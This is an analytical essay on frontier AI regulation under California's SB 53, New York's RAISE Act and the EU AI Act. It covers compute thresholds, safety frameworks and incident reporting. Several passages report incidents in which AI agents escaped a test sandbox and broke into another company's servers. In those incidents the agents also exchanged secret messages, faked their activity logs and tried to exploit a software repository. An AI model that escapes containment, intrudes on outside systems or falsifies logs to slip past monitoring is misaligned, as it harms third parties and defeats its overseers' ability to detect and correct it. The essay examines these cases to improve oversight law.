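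A law covers fewer models or companies if they must meet two criteria than if meeting either one is enough. California's SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, tried both approaches. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares its versions. The May 2024 version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The second criterion was meant to cover newer models that needed less compute to perform as well. The final version covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, so that the law would not extend to ordinary companies as computing got cheaper. At the prices used earlier for Larch-4, a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $185 million, so it would drop below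 the $100 million threshold once prices fell by almost half.

### Estimating a model's compute

Outsiders can estimate the compute of a pretraining run from two numbers:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to six operations. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

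6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This example is above the EU threshold and below the American one. It is close to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. The 400-billion-parameter model would need about 42 trillion training tokens to pass 10^26 operations.

For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting 37 billion parameters gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU threshold. Mistakenly counting all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25. The formula also leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training, which the developer has to add.

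For most leading models, neither number is public. Epoch AI's list of models above the EU threshold, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 models, plus 22 more that might belong there. Epoch AI considered its estimates precise for only nine of the 33 and could give no figure for eight. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could move GPT-4.5, estimated at 6.4 × 10^25, across the American threshold.

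Only two models on the list have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Later data from Epoch AI add Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, the largest known run as of July 2026. The actual number for late 2026 is surely higher than three. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. These counts treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, but a law might treat them separately.

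The public therefore cannot reliably tell which models the state laws cover. Illinois will help a little by publishing a list of the large frontier developers that have filed statements with the state.

### What weakens compute tests

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. Epoch AI's middle projection is that more than 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Many of these models will be far behind the frontier by then, but regulators with few technical staff will still have to spend time on them.

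Dangerous models could fall below the threshold. One cause is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suppose Larch-4 has a trillion parameters and generates a trillion tokens of worked answers. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the answers take 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Larch then uses another 1.8 × 10^24 to train Larch-4 Mini, with 30 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens that include those answers. The total is 3.8 × 10^24, well under half the EU threshold and about a twenty-sixth of the American one, but Mini might still have much of Larch-4's skill at hacking.

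New York's RAISE Act, as the governor first signed it in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The amended Act dropped that clause. Even under the original, it would have been debatable whether Mini was covered. At the same prices as before, its training would cost about $3.3 million, or $7 million if Larch had to include the cost of generating the answers. The AI Act's preamble counts the generation of artificial training data as training compute, while SB 53 doesn't mention it.

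Ordinary gains in efficiency have a similar effect. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is just above the EU threshold and far below the American one.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it may add more ability per operation than pretraining does. If so, two models with equal totals under any of the four laws, which all count reinforcement learning, could differ greatly in what they can do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that reinforcement learning used to take up around 1% of a training budget, and that by mid-2025 industry observers put later training at 10% to 20%.

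None of the four laws counts the computation a model uses when it answers. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it responds and does better on many tasks the longer it runs. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger frontier models at mathematics and coding. Epoch AI thinks o1-mini was probably trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below even the EU threshold. Developers can also run many copies of a model together, as in the Hugging Face break-in, and the model's training compute doesn't indicate what the copies can do as a group.

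The compute used in frontier training runs is still growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's 2026 data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) therefore now looks too strong in arguing that larger pretraining runs might stop driving progress, and that laws built around them would then fail. But compute has become a poor way to rank the leading models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

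Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a compute threshold works best as an easy first filter for finding models that may deserve a closer look. That seems right, because the companies with the largest training runs are still mostly the ones a regulator needs to know about. But compute shouldn't be the only criterion for deciding which developers and models the law covers.

### Testing for capability

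A capability test comes closer to what legislators care about. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined its main category partly by capability. The category covered models that performed very well, or that someone could easily modify to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. But until officials could write better criteria, the order's reporting rules used compute thresholds of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

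It had good reason to do so. Experts disagree about which tests to trust and what to measure, from performance in hacking exercises to perplexity (how well a model predicts text). Test results also come too late to govern training or to protect the weights during it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a capability trigger would reward developers for not investigating their models. If Larch comes under the law only when it finds that Larch-4 can help make a pathogen, it has a reason not to run the test. Government testers could reduce this problem, but they would first need legal authority to access a model that the law does not yet cover.

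### Designation and updating

The EU deals with some of these problems by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must judge whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of models in the stricter category, using criteria that include its size, training data, test results and number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider its decision, but must wait at least six months and give new reasons.

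In principle, this could cover Larch-4 Mini or a powerful model from a small company. But the Commission would have to notice the model first, and Caputo expects the Commission to rely mainly on the compute threshold because it cannot examine every general-purpose model in depth. Leaving the decision to officials also makes it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law will apply.

The American states have no such power. Their thresholds are in statutes, and an agency generally cannot override a statutory definition by regulation, as Bullock and colleagues explain. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and send recommendations to the legislature, with the first due by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result.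 These criteria are sensible, but they favour compute and revenue over capability. The procedure is also slow for this field. If training runs grow fivefold each year and the legislature takes two years to act on a recommendation, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger by then.

Congress could let a federal agency set the threshold, but it would need to grant that power clearly. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. A company that didn't want to be covered could challenge a new threshold on either ground.

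### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties by choosing companies directly. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, though they stress that the figure is only illustrative. American bank regulation already works partly this way, with closer scrutiny for banks that have $250 billion or more in assets, whatever products they sell.

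Proponents of regulating developers rather than individual models argue mainly that much of the danger does not come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might also combine two models that are fairly safe separately, such as a capable agent without knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model with that knowledge. A law aimed at the developer can cover all of these risks.

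Covering companies based on how much they spend on AI would end some arguments about definitions. Developers constantly update, combine and fine-tune their models, so a law that requires a report on each "new model" has to define what counts as new. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in any of its models or systems. Legislators can also keep track of which companies spend billions on AI more easily than they can training methods.

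Larch could try to evade such a law by dividing its research among several subsidiaries that each spend $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and that it would be easy to spot among so few companies. SB 53 already adds up the revenues of affiliates, and a spending test could do the same. There would still be disputes over what counts as AI research, for example when Larch uses the same chips for experiments and for customers. These disputes would hardly matter for the biggest developers, because their spending is so far above the threshold. OpenAI's computing commitments for 2026 alone are about 50 times the sample threshold.

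Small developers are much harder to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues caution against generic tests of company size because small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. Someone who distilled Larch-4 for $7 million would fall far below a $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach might not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and say they have no very good answer. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure. They also mention strict limits on possessing powerful models, but say these would threaten personal liberty. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

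That last point is persuasive, and it supports a company test for duties such as securing weights and overseeing internal use. To address the spread of dangerous models, a government would also need something like the EU's power of designation. SB 53 is already partly company-based, since a model's compute triggers it but many of its duties concern the company's conduct. It leaves small developers for later. The legislature found that their models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

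## Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents

California, New York and Illinois impose much the same duties on the large frontier developers they cover. Each developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework does not need government approval. California also protects employees who act as whistleblowers.

The leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published such plans in 2023 and 2024, when a company that broke its own plan risked little more than embarrassment. According to a California State Senate press release from Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". It does this mainly by letting the state fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework.

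Suppose Larch's framework says that if a model passes a certain virology test, two outside teams must try to defeat its safeguards before release. Before SB 53, Larch could have skipped the second team and told nobody. Skipping it would now be a violation, and the attorney general would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed. But Larch chose the test, the pass mark and the number of teams. If it had promised only to "consider outside testing where appropriate", the state would have almost nothing to enforce.

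### The evidence dilemma

Legislators left these choices to developers partly because they did not know what else to require. Bommasani and colleagues, whose report shaped SB 53, called this the evidence dilemma. Singer and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement the law, that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law written in 2023 that prescribed particular tests would probably have focused on what a chatbot tells its user, and might not have covered hundreds of agents coordinating an attack on another company.

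Disclosure is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence in the meantime. Developers hold most of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions but makes them disclose their reasoning and results, which government bodies then check. Bommasani and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify". John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, who compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This argument works only if the important evidence reaches the people who write the next law, which depends on the details of each duty.

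### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers such as Larch.

In the text that AGORA reproduces, the safety framework must cover ten topics. Larch has to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it tests whether a model has crossed one, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The Act only requires Larch to describe how it "approaches" each topic, so Larch could arguably satisfy the item on outside assessors by writing that it seldom uses them. Larch must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new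 version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The report can be part of a system card, the technical document companies usually publish with a model. Larch may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A "substantially modified" model also needs a new report, although Larch defines in its own framework which modifications are substantial.

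Larch sends its quarterly summaries of risk from internal use confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing.

**Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year.

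Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The Act protects whistleblowers who are "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Larch may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. It must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures with its officers and directors every quarter. If a fired employee shows that their warning contributed to the decision,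 Larch must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for protection. An engineer on Larch's pretraining team who came across something alarming would probably not be a covered employee, nor would a contractor. California's general whistleblower law still protects an engineer who reports a breach of SB 53, but a dangerous practice may not break any law.

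**Penalties.** Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If Larch earns $3 billion a year, $1 million is about three hours of its revenue. The penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers, so a laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales has to report critical safety incidents but faces no fine under the law if it fails to do so.

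### What New York changes

Early summaries of New York's RAISE Act describe a version that will never take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025, but objected in a memorandum that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a text that draws heavily on California's law but keeps several of New York's own provisions, and she signed it in March 2026.

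The amended text from the New York State Senate repeats most of SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of a critical safety incident. These are the main differences:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each topic | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for most incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after concluding, or having enough facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
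| Schedule for internal-risk summaries | Quarterly, unless the developer chooses another | Quarterly, unless the state agrees to another |
| Oversight | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
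| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |

From 1 January 2027, a large developer must have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the developer's main owners and gives contact details. The state can charge $1,000 for each day it is missing. The requirement is closer to registering a company than to licensing a model, because the Act gives the office no power to judge whether the model is safe.

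New York's office could matter more than the state's shorter deadline because the office can write rules to implement the Act. It may consider new reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. California's emergency office has no comparable power, so the legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require the same information.

### What the first year produced

The published documents are the easiest part to check. Anthropic released a separate compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and developers have continued to publish system cards. At least one threshold in a company's plan seems to have affected its conduct. In August 2026 OpenAI said that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for hacking ability, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). But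 this came within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had many other reasons to be careful.

The first public allegation of a breach came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had broken its own commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The group read OpenAI's published framework as requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model rated high-risk in cybersecurity. OpenAI said those safeguards were needed only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The group could make its allegation only because the framework was public, but OpenAI also benefited from having worded it ambiguously.

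California does not appear to have penalised anyone under SB 53 yet. Its lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in relies on older laws, and the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not cite SB 53. The state's investigation seems to have found more than OpenAI chose to publish, including dozens of further losses of control, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint.

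The number of incidents developers have reported under SB 53 is not public, and the first annual summary is not due until January. At a hearing on 10 August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Outsiders can check whether a framework is online, but they cannot check whether Larch sent the state an honest account of its internal risks.

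### Whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported

At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident, and the break-in clearly falls outside three of them.

The first is accessing, stealing or altering a frontier model's weights without authorisation, when this results in death or bodily injury. The agents broke into another company, but nobody has reported an injury. SB 53's whistleblower chapter also covers weight theft that results in property damage, but its reporting chapter does not. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how the duty to report hacking incidents became weaker before the bill passed.

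The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct closely fits part of the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But the harm must also reach the Act's catastrophic scale, and the harm from the break-in was far smaller.

The third is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but again nobody was hurt.

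The fourth kind of incident is a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be injured, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

The break-in arguably met this definition. Mission Local, citing an investigation by the independent evaluator METR, reports that the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs looks like deception that undermines monitoring. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that reading seems too broad. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and the exclusion should not apply unless the company had designed the test to elicit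 deception against itself.

The last condition is harder to settle. OpenAI could say that agents trying to cheat on a test did not materially increase the risk of mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage. An opponent could answer that a larger disaster might begin in just this way, with agents able to escape a sandbox, falsify logs and attack a stranger's servers. Snow gave his view before METR published its fuller findings in late August. Those findings might have changed his answer, but the Act doesn't say how to decide what counts as a material increase.

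So California law probably did not require anyone to report one of the most serious AI incidents of the year. New York's faster deadline would not have helped, because its law uses the same definition. The EU has had similar trouble. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report an incident in May involving RubyGems, a software repository, and attributes this partly to uncertainty over what the reporting duty covers.

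Even under a much broader definition, reporting would depend on the developer noticing the incident. The 15 days run from discovery, so poor monitoring delays the report. According to the complaint, OpenAI has said that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

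### How much disclosure can do

Critics have good reason to expect boilerplate safety plans, because a developer takes on more legal risk when it makes promises precise enough for the attorney general to enforce. Even before SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues found much of the industry's transparency performative, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The ban on misleading statements helps a little, but a vague plan can still be honest. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" could help more if the state's new office insists on it. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, according to Singer and colleagues.

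A more basic objection is that SB 53 sets no minimum standard of safety. If Larch publishes a framework that accepts a high chance of helping someone build a biological weapon, and then follows it, Larch has probably complied. Defenders can reply that legislators would struggle to choose the right limit, and that publishing such a framework would ruin Larch's reputation, including with investors and corporate customers. The argument about reputation has some force for dramatic admissions, but much less for a technical threshold that few people outside the field can interpret.

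Developers can also weaken their plans. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 allows such changes if the company publishes them with a justification. Larch might try to relax a threshold on 1 March, release Larch-4 on 5 March and publish the new framework on 30 March. The attorney general could argue that the old version bound Larch until it published the new one, but the Act doesn't settle the point. Still, Larch can no longer drop its framework altogether, and it has to explain changes that it could once have made quietly.

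The "trust but verify" approach is weaker on verification. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement. Singer and colleagues say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

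The incident definition looks like the easiest part to fix. California could require a report whenever a model escapes its test environment or enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is injured. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all of an AI company's cybersecurity problems, and too many trivial reports could bury the important ones. But even 80 reports from one company would be manageable. OpenAI opposed SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*) but now wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

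Regulators may find it harder to track developers' internal use of AI through disclosure. Singer and colleagues warn that California will also have to respond to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. This would happen inside the developer, and the state's main regular source of information about internal use is a quarterly summary. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had been doubling every month. If that continued, their use would grow eightfold between one summary and the next.

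## The European Union's supervision of general-purpose models

Like California, the EU starts from a safety plan that the developer writes itself. But the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can also demand internal documents, test a model and order a developer to take it off the market.

### How models entered a law about uses

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about applications of AI. It would ban a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as hiring and credit scoring. The final Act keeps that structure. The banned practices listed in the Commission's *Scope and objectives* include monitoring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and using biometric data to infer someone's race or religion.

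A model with thousands of possible uses had no obvious place in this scheme. A recruiter that built a hiring tool on Larch-4 would have to answer for training data it had never seen. The problem became urgent when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of such models. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead, partly to protect European start-ups. The compromise reached in December made the duties binding but broadly worded, with a code of practice to supply the detail.

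The Act has two tiers of duties for models. The lower tier applies to every general-purpose model on the EU market. The developer must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two of these duties.

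The upper tier applies to models with "systemic risk", which are mostly those above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Their developers must also:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware

The Act gives very little detail on how to do any of this, and much of that detail is instead in the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, drafted the Code and the Commission endorsed it, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to the lower tier, and its Safety and Security chapter corresponds to the upper one.

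### Larch-4 under the Code

Suppose Larch has signed the whole Code. After notifying the Commission that Larch-4 will cross the threshold, Larch has four weeks to complete its safety framework, and must finish it at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.

The framework must set risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger, usually defined by what the model can do. One tier might be "gives a biology student substantial help in making a known pathogen". Larch must also state what safeguards each tier requires and when it expects a model to reach tiers that its current models have not reached. While Larch-4 is in training, Larch runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as each doubling of training compute.

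Before release, Larch carries out a full risk assessment. It must always consider four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Larch must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it tests the model, works out how harm might happen and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, Larch must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, or hold the model back. The Code requires this process for continuing development as well as for release.

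Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The first applies if Larch-4 is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process or was on sale before the Code came out. To qualify, Larch-4 must not create new ways to cause harm or score higher on relevant benchmarks, and Larch must know of no other reason to expect more risk. A more capable flagship model would rarely qualify. The second exception applies if Larch searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Who counts as "suitable" is somewhat open to interpretation, and the AI Office has since published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on the qualifications and independence that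 evaluators need.

Larch puts all this into a model report. The report explains why Larch considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail, and it includes the outside evaluators' findings. Larch must send it to the AI Office by release day, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and take another 15 business days to finish. Larch doesn't need the AI Office's approval, so it could release the model the same day it sends the report. For its most capable models, Larch generally has to update the report at least every six months. The public sees only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

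After release, Larch has to report serious incidents. The deadline depends on the harm and runs from when Larch learns that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
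| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Larch must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code is much better suited than SB 53 to an event like the Hugging Face break-in, because its category for cybersecurity breaches doesn't require anyone to have been injured.

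### What the AI Office can do

Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can now demand documents and information. If these don't settle whether Larch has complied, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate Larch-4 itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using an API or even the source code. It can then require Larch to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The office can order Larch to reduce a risk only if the office's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so it needs to be able to test frontier models well to use this power. Larch can offer binding commitments to avoid an order.

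The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). If Larch has annual revenue of $3 billion, its maximum fine would be $90 million, or about eleven days of revenue. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model.

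The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect a few days before the August 2026 date, did not change that date. It did postpone most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were due to start on the same day, so some people thought the whole Act had been delayed. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out before the Omnibus passed that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over models. Larch therefore has to comply with the rules for Larch-4 now, while the rules on high-risk hiring tools won't apply to the recruiter until December 2027.

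### What has happened so far

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and said the Act's other requirements would harm innovation. Meta refused to sign any of it.

The AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", and the European Commission says it may use its formal powers when these are not enough. On 24 August, three weeks after those powers began, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for the developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission asked how developers stop "humans or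 AI" from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Many developers had published only sketchy summaries of their training data, or none.

OpenAI's incidents have tested the reporting duty. The company notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed it had filed no formal report on the May RubyGems incident. Independent researchers who brought that incident to light said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a software vulnerability. OpenAI said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation. The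 company also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

OpenAI seems to be reading the duty to report serious incidents narrowly, and the wording makes that easy. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death or serious harm to property, and the Code covers only "serious" breaches. An attempted attack that achieved nothing might not count under either. This is unfortunate because reports of failed attempts could alert a regulator to a problem before anyone suffers a loss. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

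The Commission has become more forceful since the summer. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin (2026)) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

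The European Union has not announced any fines or orders to withdraw a model under its rules for general-purpose models. There is little sign so far that the rules have delayed releases. Meta kept some of its Llama models from European users in 2024 and 2025 and blamed unpredictable regulation, but it did so before the rules applied, and its main dispute with regulators was over privacy law.

### Whether the Act covers testing inside a company

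The possible cases against OpenAI and Anthropic depend on whether the Act covers incidents during testing. It does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents broke out during tests. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts therefore question how far the AI Office's powers extend. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

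The Commission has a reasonable argument that the Act covers unreleased versions of systemic-risk models already on the market. The Act requires developers of these models to manage risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. The Commission's guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as the same model. Suppose Larch already sells Larch-4 in Europe and is testing a version of it with extra training in hacking. On this reading, the test version belongs to a model that is on the market, so Larch has to manage its risks too.

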